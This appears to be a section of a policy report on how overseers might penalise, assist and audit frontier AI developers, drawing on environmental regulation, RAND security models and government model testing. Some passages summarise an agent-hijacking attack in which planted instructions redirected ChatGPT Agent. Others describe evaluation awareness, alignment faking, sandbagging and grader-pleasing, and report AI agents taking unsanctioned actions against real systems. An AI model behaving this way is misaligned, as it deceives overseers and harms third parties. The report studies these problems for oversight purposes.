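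Both ideas depend on repeated contact. A mild first response makes sense only if the overseer will meet the offender again, remember what happened and respond more harshly the next time. Farmers who share a canal see each other constantly and expect to for decades. Frontier developers partly meet this condition. They are few, make similar promises and release new models regularly, so an overseer would have many chances to respond. But a developer that thinks the race will be decided in the next two or three years may not care much what happens to repeat offenders after that. Developers also cannot see each other's training runs as farmers can see a neighbour's open sluice gate.

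The most severe penalty, at the top of the pyramid, must also be credible. If a company is sure that the regulator will never use it, the warnings lower down lose much of their force. Closing down a large AI developer would hurt its customers, who may include the government, so the threat is hard to believe. A smaller threat might work better. For example, an overseer could bar the company from releasing a particular model until it had completed the tests it had promised. The delay would be expensive for the company, but everyone else could tolerate it.

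Starting with mild penalties also assumes that the first breach does limited harm. Someone who takes too much water can take less next week, and a company can still publish a late safety report, but nobody can recover stolen model weights. The overseer should therefore be able to start with heavy penalties when a breach could cause severe or irreversible damage, and reserve the gentle start for paperwork and honest mistakes.

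Regulators around the world use responsive regulation, but van der Heijden and Batura caution that "there is no firm evidence base that it always delivers". They add that its supporters value unpredictability, since a company cannot plan around a response it cannot foresee. Unpredictability seems a bad choice for AI because, with so few developers, any unexpected penalty would look like favouritism towards the others. A published escalation rule would at least let outsiders check that the overseer treats developers alike.

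### A safety programme without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme was close to an experiment in management without enforcement. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public opinion of the whole industry fell. The main American trade association responded in 1989 by launching the programme and making it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, describes the programme's design.

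Responsible Care closely resembled AI developers' promises. It had ten guiding principles and six codes with over a hundred management practices. The codes specified what companies should do but not what they should achieve, so a company could satisfy a promise of "ongoing reduction" in waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and submitted the results with its chief executive's signature, but no outsider had to verify them. A member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist": it offered help to companies that were falling behind, but it had never expelled anyone, even though its policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes.

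Supporters expected the programme to work through shame, shared values and the exchange of good methods, and the association organised thousands of meetings to encourage these. Critics expected free riding. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry bears much of the cost when self-regulation fails, so each company has too little reason to try. If bad performers can join, they may do so to hide among good ones, which economists call adverse selection. If nobody checks, members may adopt the codes on paper and skip the expensive parts, which is a form of moral hazard. King and Lenox add that a common programme can be a "smoke screen", because it makes companies look alike from outside.

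The results supported the critics, as members had cut their pollution more slowly than the rest of the industry. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the researchers had sampled 1,500 chemical companies and adjusted for plant size and type of product.

It is less clear that the programme caused this. Companies choose whether to join the association, and those that do may have unusually dirty plants or unusually good prospects for cleaning them up. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* notes that when King and Lenox used a method that accounts for such lasting differences between companies, they found no statistically significant effect in either direction. That method relies on companies that changed their membership status, and few did.

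Gamper-Rabindran and Finger then ran a better test, using 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 companies between 1988 and 2001. They needed something that made a company more likely to join but didn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying, so they used the circumstances of the company's other plants. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey gives Dow Chemical a reason to join, Dow's Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar ones outside the programme helped them get closer to measuring the effect of membership itself. The method assumes that Dow doesn't pass on cleaner technology from New Jersey to Louisiana.

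The analysis showed no reduction in pollution from membership relative to plant size, measured by number of employees. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 7–9%. The average plant was cutting this figure by about 6% a year, so joining would have offset roughly a year of progress. Because the increase does not appear in every version, it is safer to conclude that membership had no benefit than that it did harm.

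The industry later added outside verification and a system for "disciplining and helping noncompliant firms" to the programme, according to King's account in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. His later research with Lenox and Ann Terlaak found that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduce toxic chemicals. This is encouraging for a combined approach, but the industry also replaced the programme's leadership at the same time, so we can't tell how much the penalties contributed.

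Responsible Care is the evidence here that applies most directly to AI, because its members included large, rich companies that had promised to follow broadly worded practices and graded themselves. There are far fewer frontier developers than the association's 180 or so members, which should help somewhat, because in a small group one company may value the industry's reputation enough to do more than its share. But the temptation to cut corners is also greater, since a developer that does so may gain a lead over its rivals as well as save money.

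American law required plants to report their toxic emissions whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, and without those reports the researchers could not have discovered that the programme was failing. Most AI safety promises have no comparable reporting requirement. If Responsible Care had covered AI models, the only evidence might have been its members' own reports, which would not have shown the failure.

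Trade associations also face a legal obstacle because, as King and Lenox note, competition law often limits how far companies in an industry can punish one another. The American nuclear industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, worked around this limit by twice passing its assessment of a plant to the government's nuclear regulator, which could carry out its own inspection. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. An AI industry group could play a similar role if a public authority had the power to act on its reports.

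### Escalation in air pollution and ozone rules

Responsible Care shows what can go wrong without penalties, but American air pollution law provides better evidence on whether penalties should escalate. The Environmental Protection Agency labels serious and repeat offenders "high priority violators", and these plants face higher fines. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses real data to model how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment under this system. It estimates that if past violations no longer affected a plant's treatment, the damage from pollution would be 164% higher with the same overall level of fines.

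This is probably because escalation gives a plant two reasons to fix a problem. It avoids a fine now and avoids becoming subject to much larger fines later. A regulator can therefore induce more investment with the same amount of punishment. However, the 164% figure was calculated from a model, not observed in a country that abolished escalation.

The principle probably applies to AI developers, but the number does not. The regulator deals with many plants, which it can inspect repeatedly, and the owners can generally buy equipment that solves the problem. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they may be unable to buy a reliable solution for some of their promises, such as keeping a very capable model under control. The fines would also need to be far larger to have a similar effect.

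The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mixes help and enforcement more evenly. Tallberg reports that its bodies give countries financial support, assess new technology and review each country's progress. These measures are enough for most breaches, but Russia's neglect of its obligations was resolved only after institutions connected with the treaty threatened penalties. David Victor, who studied the treaty's compliance procedure, thought it worked best when it used both approaches, with tougher measures in reserve for countries that would not respond to management alone.

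Russia is only one case, but Victor and his colleagues found something similar in eight areas of environmental regulation. Penalties worked when parties used them, "especially when the sanction has been to withdraw assistance". An overseer that provides help can withdraw it as a penalty without needing a court or police.

The threat of withdrawing assistance gives less leverage over companies with billions of dollars. A frontier developer would hardly notice the loss of a grant, so the assistance must be something it cannot easily buy, such as a government's secret information about who is trying to steal its models. Funding would still give leverage over a small developer that has trouble paying for safety tests. But withdrawing it could leave the developer less able to comply, so the overseer would first have to be confident that the developer was unwilling to comply rather than unable.

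## Technical assistance to developers

Governments can help rich developers by sharing secret intelligence, by providing staff who can attack a computer system the way a hostile state would, and by settling what a commitment means in a way that rival companies will accept. Some of this help already exists, and model testing is the best-documented kind.

### Testing by governments

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models that companies give them voluntarily. Their researchers have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*.

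In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. Burges Salmon, a law firm, says CAISI found two new vulnerabilities that, in certain conditions, would let an attacker control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find them. CAISI got past OpenAI's AI-based protections by combining these conventional software flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI, which fixed the problem within one business day.

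This help enabled OpenAI to protect users from flaws it had not known about, and finding them took expertise in both ordinary hacking and AI. But the fix was evidently quick, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to make it, so we can learn little from this case about how a developer would respond to a finding that required it to delay a launch by three months.

UK AISI had deeper access when it tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. According to Burges Salmon, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed its products, how it enforces its usage policies, and how it trains the classifiers that detect prohibited content.

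### Threat information and the security of weights

The White House signatories scored worst on protecting model weights, which is where governments have the most to offer. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, have defined five levels of security for weights. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that no company had yet reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top levels are meant to withstand attacks by states, and Belfield thought companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies to reach them.

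*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a later RAND report, examines what such help should include, drawing on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. One person from industry complained that the government shares too much tactical data, such as the technical traces of a known attack, which companies can often get for themselves. Companies have more use for strategic assessments of which states are targeting them and how hard, because these help executives decide how much to spend on security.

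Secrecy can make it hard for the government to share intelligence with AI companies. The government could give some of a company's staff security clearances, or write a "tearline", a version of a secret report that leaves out how the government got the information. In the RAND example, intelligence officers write a tearline about a phishing campaign against AI companies, and one lead agency passes it on. The companies search their systems for signs of the campaign and report back to the agency, even if they find nothing. The agency then shares the combined findings with the intelligence officers and gives more details to the companies that found something. Sharing more information is not always better, because a security team can overlook a serious warning among dozens of trivial ones.

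Government red teams could also attack a company's systems to find ways to reach the model weights. Commercial engagements typically last two to three months, whereas the US cybersecurity agency CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Some government teams can also copy attack methods that they know only from classified intelligence. Mitch and colleagues also suggest government vetting of employees, which already exists for transport workers and which companies cannot carry out themselves. These measures all help companies that want to comply but are unable to do so on their own.

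### Guidance, shared tools and the Frontier Model Forum

A company that does not understand what it has promised needs an explanation more than it needs red-teaming. According to Mitch and colleagues, overseers in older compliance systems supply templates and training, and auditors often explain how a general rule applies to a particular site. The EU's AI Office holds compliance dialogues with developers, but the Seoul commitments did not make anyone responsible for interpreting them. If someone had told IBM in March 2025 that a summary of its existing practices did not count as a safety framework, IBM could have written a framework or openly refused.

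Technical standards are another form of guidance. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting model weights with existing security standards and found several that no standard covered in detail. One was limiting how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights, which would slow a thief down. Until there is a standard, a company that promises "robust" security can reasonably say it doesn't know how much is enough. NIST, the US standards agency, is trying to write AI standards faster by publishing very early drafts, although this risks standardizing a method before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

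Shared evaluation tools make tests easier to compare and cheaper, which helps companies that cannot afford much testing. UK AISI has released optstop, a free program that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. It has also worked with CAISI on an assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3, which may be a step toward tests that several governments accept. A common test also clarifies what a promise to "evaluate" a model requires.

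Companies pool some of this work through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that the Accord's signatories chose for coordination. Its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and they develop common safety practices. Learning from problems it has not had itself helps each member comply. Companies may also be franker with each other than with a government. The Forum is much less useful when a company is unwilling to comply. Mitch and colleagues think it could eventually certify companies, but that no industry group yet works at the scale this would need.

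### RAND's four models

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American compliance systems, in areas such as nuclear power, health records and payment cards, and designed four possible arrangements for AI security. The table gives their ratings.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | What happens if a company does not comply | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
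| Mandatory standards | A government institute with powers from Congress | A plan to correct the problem, then fines, suspension of training or deployment, and publicity | High | High | Heavy |
| Approval for federal use | The office that approves cloud services for federal agencies | A plan to correct the problem, then loss of approval | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium of developers | A plan to correct the problem, then loss of certification and publicity | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
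| Collaboration | Government and companies together | Nothing formal | Low | Low | Light |

Collaboration consists almost entirely of the assistance covered in this section: joint work on standards, intelligence, red teams and staff vetting. Companies choose what to accept, so the model is easy to start, but its ratings are low because the help reaches only companies that want it.

The older systems give good reason to doubt that willingness is enough, even when requirements are written down. American health regulators at first relied mainly on organisations' own assessments of how well they protected patient records, and found widespread non-compliance once they began auditing. The Defense Department let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity, and a 2019 audit of a sample found that some did not even use multifactor authentication.

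Under the mandatory model, a company that fails an inspection gets help before it faces penalties. It receives a corrective plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical failures and 90 days for moderate ones, and talks to the institute's staff every month. If it finishes the plan, it returns to good standing without a fine. Otherwise, fines might start at $100,000 and rise to $10 million plus $5 million a day for the worst violations. The RAND team suggests capping the total at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2%.

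The ratings are informed guesses, because Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security performance to say which of the older systems gave the best protection, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies. The ranking seems right, but collaboration is compatible with the other three approaches and could be the first step in any of them.

### Evidence from environmental regulation

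The AI examples are single cases, so evidence about the average effect of assistance has to come from elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long advised businesses on complying with its rules. Stafford (2011), in *Do 'Carrots' Work?*, studied almost 350,000 sites that produce hazardous waste. In 2006, the rate of advisory visits across the EPA's ten regions ranged from 6 to 1,465 per 100,000 facilities, and Stafford tested whether this difference affected violations in 2007. Regulators discover violations only where they inspect, and they inspect suspicious sites more often, so she modelled the chance of an inspection and the chance of a violation together.

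A typical site had about an 8% probability of a violation. Two more advisory visits per 1,000 facilities in a region lowered that probability by 0.7 percentage points, while 18 more inspections per 1,000 facilities in a state lowered it by 1.46 points. Each increase is one standard deviation.

The estimated effect of advice is suspiciously large, so advice may not be as good value as these figures suggest. Two visits can hardly prevent seven violations unless the advice spreads to sites that nobody visited. It may well spread, but regions with many visits may also differ in ways Stafford could not measure, and there are only ten regions. Her two other measures of federal help, the number of businesses reached and the number of guides and workshops produced, had no significant effect, and neither did having a state assistance programme.

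*Measuring the Effects of EPA Compliance Assistance in the Auto Body Sector* (Dyke-Redmond, Leggett and Crow, 2012) reports a less encouraging result from a randomised trial of car repair shops in Massachusetts, run before a new rule on paint fumes took effect. The EPA offered workshops and webinars to a randomly chosen group and made the control group wait. Observers then visited both groups and scored them on 20 measures, such as whether drums of hazardous waste had proper labels. The two groups' scores did not differ enough to matter.

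Only 15% of the shops in the first group attended any workshops. Their rate of correct drum labelling was 33 percentage points higher than that of the shops that didn't attend, though perhaps conscientious owners were more likely to come. Even if the workshops caused the entire difference, they would have raised the group's average by only about five points, which the trial might not have detected. On half the measures, over 90% of the control group already complied, leaving little room for improvement. The trial is therefore weak evidence against the workshops, but good evidence that offering help achieves little when most people don't accept it.

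A longer comparison, which included site visits, had similarly weak results. Over a year, Massachusetts shops improved significantly more on three of 17 measures than shops in Virginia, which got no such offer. The Virginia shops improved more on about half of the measures.

Some of the more favourable evidence comes from the agencies providing the help. EPA (2015) reports that one state agency's visits improved compliance at the visited sites for at least six months, based on data from the agency's own field staff. Stafford later surveyed 1,684 people who had attended New Hampshire's hazardous waste training, according to ECOS, an association of state environmental agencies. Slides on that survey from ECOS (2019) list this question among its limitations: "Are they telling us what we want to hear?" The car repair study shows that self-reports can be inaccurate. Shops' telephone reports differed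 significantly from what observers saw on five of 13 measures, although on three of the five the shops were doing better than they had claimed.

Together, these studies make it plausible that tailored visits help the businesses that accept them, but they give little reason to expect that general workshops or optional help will change an industry.

### Whether rich companies should get help

The leading AI developers have plenty of money and expertise, but Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that a public subsidy can still change what a rich company does with its next dollar. His example is the American tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Pharmaceutical companies could already afford the research but preferred more profitable drugs, and in the decades after the credit began, hundreds of drugs for rare diseases won approval. Arbel sees the same problem in AI. OpenAI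 publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but by his account gave the team only 1% to 2%.

This reply is fair in principle, but it depends on telling safety research apart from work that mainly makes models more capable. Arbel proposes audits, and argues that a company would be irrational to devise an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy. But a company could divert the subsidy simply by stretching the label "safety" to cover research it already planned, and the public would then be paying for nothing new. Giving developers help that they cannot buy avoids this problem.

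### Help in place of penalties

A government may also offer help because it would rather not enforce. The EPA's strategic plan for 2000 presented advice as a supplement to strong enforcement, but by 2003, under the Bush administration, advice came first on the agency's list of methods and enforcement last. Between 1998 and 2008 its enforcement office shrank from about 3,900 staff to 3,400. The Obama administration then proposed to abolish the separate budget for advice and spend the money on monitoring and enforcement. Stafford found no sign that either administration had based its choice on an evaluation of whether advice worked.

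Her data give mixed support to the worry. Federal visits did not make inspections less likely. In states with their own assistance programmes, however, the smallest waste producers were less likely to be inspected, while the next size up were more likely. She also tested whether advice works better where penalties are higher, but the relationship was tiny and its direction varied with business size. Help and penalties may each be useful without strengthening each other, which is a weaker claim than Tallberg's.

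The temptation is greater in AI, where governments have more help to offer companies than penalties to threaten them with. Mitch and colleagues present collaboration as an option for policymakers who are reluctant to adopt a full compliance system. One safeguard is to fund help and enforcement separately. Another is to keep a company's deadline in place while it receives help, unless the overseer publishes a reason for extending it.

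### Should the helper also inspect?

A body that both helps and inspects a company risks capture, gradually coming to serve the company's interests instead of the public's. UK AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, so its staff have a reason to stay on good terms with developers. They may also be reluctant to find fault with a safeguard they helped to design, because they would be criticising their own work.

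Companies may also hide things from an inspector that they would show someone helping them. OpenAI let UK AISI test models without their usual refusals, but its lawyers might have objected if each vulnerability could have led to a fine. There is already some tension between the two roles, as UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says its work is meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their security.

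Tests can also go wrong. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to CyberScoop, the institute admitted that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled this. If the agents' developer had promised to prevent such behaviour, UK AISI would have been a poor judge of whether the developer had broken that promise, because it would also have been judging its own conduct.

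Having one agency both assist developers and enforce commitments has advantages. Few people understand frontier models well, and two agencies would compete to hire them. A developer would also have to explain its systems only once. RAND's mandatory model therefore has one institute advise companies, inspect them and impose fines, with a separate board for major enforcement decisions. Belfield proposes an international agency, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would both spread the benefits of AI and monitor safety, partly because benefits give countries a reason to join. That reason is weaker for developers in a country that can require them to take part.

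The helper and the enforcer should probably share tools and technical staff, but the helper should have no part in decisions about penalties. The helper would keep its findings confidential while the developer fixed the problems, and would tell the enforcer only if a serious flaw remained after a fixed deadline or the developer had lied. The American nuclear industry's safety body did something similar when it passed two of its assessments to the regulator. Under such a rule, the enforcer would never have heard about the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, because OpenAI fixed them in a day. A developer could still avoid the rule by refusing all help, so the enforcer would need its own sources of information, such as audits and embedded evaluators.

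### What smaller developers need

A classified briefing is of limited use to a company whose staff have no security clearance. Google already handles classified information, but Mitch and colleagues point out that newer AI companies may lack the facilities to do so. Smaller companies often have more basic needs. Small American healthcare providers struggled to complete legally required risk assessments because they had no in-house experts. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees report that security rules keep them out of defence contracts, and the government has offered free counselling and training where it could not relax the rules.

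Stafford likewise found that federal visits clearly reduced violations among sites producing between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, but not among larger producers. For a small AI developer, equivalent help might be a template for a safety framework, a ready-made set of tests, computing time to run them and someone to answer questions.

Small companies should not automatically get easier rules, because a company with few staff can still train a dangerous AI model. RAND's mandatory model bases its requirements on training compute, not company size, and the strictest apply above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A small developer above that threshold would have to protect its weights as well as Google does, but the government could give it much more help.

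## Monitoring what developers disclose

Nearly everything outsiders know about a frontier developer's safety work comes from inside the company. A test result starts in a log, an employee summarises it in a memo, a manager decides what goes into the public report, and an overseer reads the report to judge whether the company kept its commitments. At each step someone can leave something out, by accident or on purpose. Outsiders can get closer to the original records by auditing the company, working inside it or listening to employees who come forward. All these sources depend on what the company or its staff reveal, so they are poor at detecting a training run that the company hides completely.

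### Published reports

Anyone can read a model card or risk report to see what the company claimed and whether it published on time, but reading the document is not enough to establish whether the claims are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

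When a company has good reason to keep details secret, an outsider can read the confidential version of its report and publish an opinion on it, as METR has done for several of Anthropic's risk reports. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text, an unredacted draft of a critical review by its own staff, written answers to questions, and interviews with key employees. The internal review is especially useful because it can show where the company's own staff disagreed with the published conclusions.

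These reviews may also improve the reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's section on models that automate AI research. The updated version accounted for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report, which suggests that the exchange led to corrections. But a frontier developer can release a new model in less time than these reviews take. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report on 20 October and 5 November.

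The company also usually keeps some control over what the reviewer can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning text those models produce before they answer. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. Readers of the published report have to trust METR to object if a developer withholds something important.

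### What a passed safety test proves

Published reports consist largely of test results, and it is much easier to prove that a company ran a test than that its model is safe. To prove that the company ran the tests, an auditor can read the logs, repeat a sample of the tests, and confirm that the tested model is the one the public uses. This may be enough to show that a company kept a promise to "evaluate" its models.

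A model that passes a safety test may still be dangerous, because it may recognise signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has studied this with OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. In other joint work, models increasingly favoured their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continued. Such a model might pass a test of good behaviour mainly because it has learned what graders like.

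According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic wants outside evaluators who can tell when a test has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned. A model might also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors look for sandbagging by examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers.

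A test also stops being informative once it is saturated, meaning that the best models get almost full marks. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and uses 100 biology questions to decide whether a model has reached that threshold. If a model answers 30 correctly, the developer has some evidence that it is below the threshold. Once every new model answers 97 correctly, the test can no longer provide that evidence or distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. The developer should then either assume that its models have crossed the threshold or find a harder test. But if it promised only to run the original test, it can keep doing so without breaking its promise.

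Failed tests are usually better evidence than passed ones. If testers get dangerous instructions out of a model, its safeguards have failed, but if they get nothing in three weeks, either the safeguards may be good or the testers may have lacked time or skill. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that outside evaluators often receive limited access, information and time. The European Union's code of practice for developers calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

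### Incident reports

An incident report can show that a safeguard failed in real use, which a laboratory test cannot. A company can write one only if its monitoring is good enough to notice the failure. An overseer needs the underlying logs, and preferably interviews with the staff who responded, to check the report instead of relying on the company's account of its own mistake.

A company with no incident reports may have safe models or may not be looking for problems. If an overseer penalised companies for the number of incidents they reported, it would reward those that looked least. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general claimed that the company had experienced 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An overseer with a working reporting system could compare that allegation with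 its own figure.

Reports can also come too late. OpenAI delayed reporting an incident in Australia that involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. ITPro mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of admissions that followed revelations of an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until the developer tells them, the people who run an affected system may not know that they need to repair it or warn anyone.

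A voluntary promise to report incidents "promptly" does little to prevent delay, because a company can say it is still investigating. A better promise would require a short notice to the affected organisation and the overseer within, say, 72 hours of the first reasonable suspicion, and a full report a month later. The company should be free to correct mistakes in the first notice without penalty, or its lawyers will want to wait until they are certain.

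### Reviews of whether a company follows its own policy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) proposes that developers have an outsider check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had already committed to such reviews. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether the framework itself is adequate.

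Reviewers could start with organisation charts and published policies, but these show only how the company intends to govern itself. Internal reports show how it turns those intentions into procedures, and interviews show whether staff follow them. The code and monitoring systems show whether the technical safeguards exist.

A reviewer who can do all of this is hard to find. The Big Four accounting firms have long reviewed compliance and kept defence clients' secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research know the models well but, according to Homewood and colleagues, had never carried out a compliance review. The more ambitious versions of the proposal therefore combine an accounting firm with AI specialists.

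In the minimalist version of the review, an accounting firm looks at policies and organisation charts at a time of the company's choosing. The company publicly acknowledges the review but need not reveal the result or delay anything. In the comprehensive version, accountants and specialists use all the sources every 12 months. They turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check whether each one exists. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. The minimalist version is of almost no use to outsiders, since a company could fail the review and still truthfully announce that it took place.

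Even a thorough reviewer will struggle to assess a vague framework, so Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that need more precise wording. When a reviewer cannot determine whether the company complied, it should say so, because a pass would give false reassurance. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that broad regulatory principles cost more to enforce than specific rules, so regulators and third parties must watch closely how developers apply the principles. Developers that want flexible commitments should therefore accept more intrusive monitoring.

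Companies reasonably worry that reviewers may leak the sensitive information they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found third parties caused 247 security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year. Companies can reduce the risk by vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and showing them the most sensitive documents only on site. The risk justifies precautions like these but is hardly a reason to refuse reviews, since banks and defence contractors manage to undergo them.

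### How much assurance an audit gives

An "audit" can mean three weeks of prompting a model or several years with access to everything a company does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. The table summarises their descriptions. The last column, on what a clean result could reasonably justify, is this report's addition.

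| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost | What a clean result could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of one system and some internal information about it | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Accepting that this system showed no glaring problem |
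| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of how systems work, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | Sloppiness; selective reporting of good results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Fewer routine inspections of the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full view of all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major hidden training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Good standing for the company as a whole |
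| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Reliance on the result by rival states |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. These dates and costs are loose estimates, and no track record yet shows that more expensive audits catch as much as the scale implies. But even several million dollars a year is little for a large frontier developer, so the main obstacles are probably a shortage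 of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to open their records.

Two of their rules would be useful at any level. First, auditors should state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, such as the model's version and safety settings, and the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise, a company could advertise an audit of a model it has since retrained. Second, if a company refuses access without an adequate reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. The company would then gain less by hiding bad results than it does when the report merely omits the subject.

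### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still write a lenient report if the company can hire someone else next year. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors for accuracy.

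Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% did. Many of their false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The plants presumably took the audits more seriously once they could no longer count on a favourable one. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the plants' choice of auditor and how much from the rechecks.

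Frontier developers still mostly choose their own auditors, and the White House Accord leaves that choice to them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do honest work, but it could lose much more than the audit fee if it offends Anthropic.

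Evaluators that take no fee avoid only part of this problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the nonprofit accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. The two also plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its details. An evaluator in this position may worry that it won't be invited back if its report is harsh.

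The Gujarat system could work for AI with some changes. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign auditors and have a different team repeat part of each audit. Brundage and colleagues likewise call for an "auditor of auditors" and for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. Truly random assignment would be difficult, because few organisations can audit a frontier model and many experts own shares in the companies. Rechecking would also be harder than measuring a chimney again and comparing two numbers, because two honest auditors might disagree about whether a company's safeguards are "robust". AI auditors' independence is probably a greater concern for this reason, since biased judgements are hard to expose.

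### Evaluators inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, then investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total.

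The three researchers had far more material than they could read, so they "had to heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents. In their report, they warned that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers and were much less reliable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The inquiry could therefore establish what happened in the records the researchers examined themselves, but it provided much weaker evidence that nothing else important had happened. More days on site would have strengthened that evidence.

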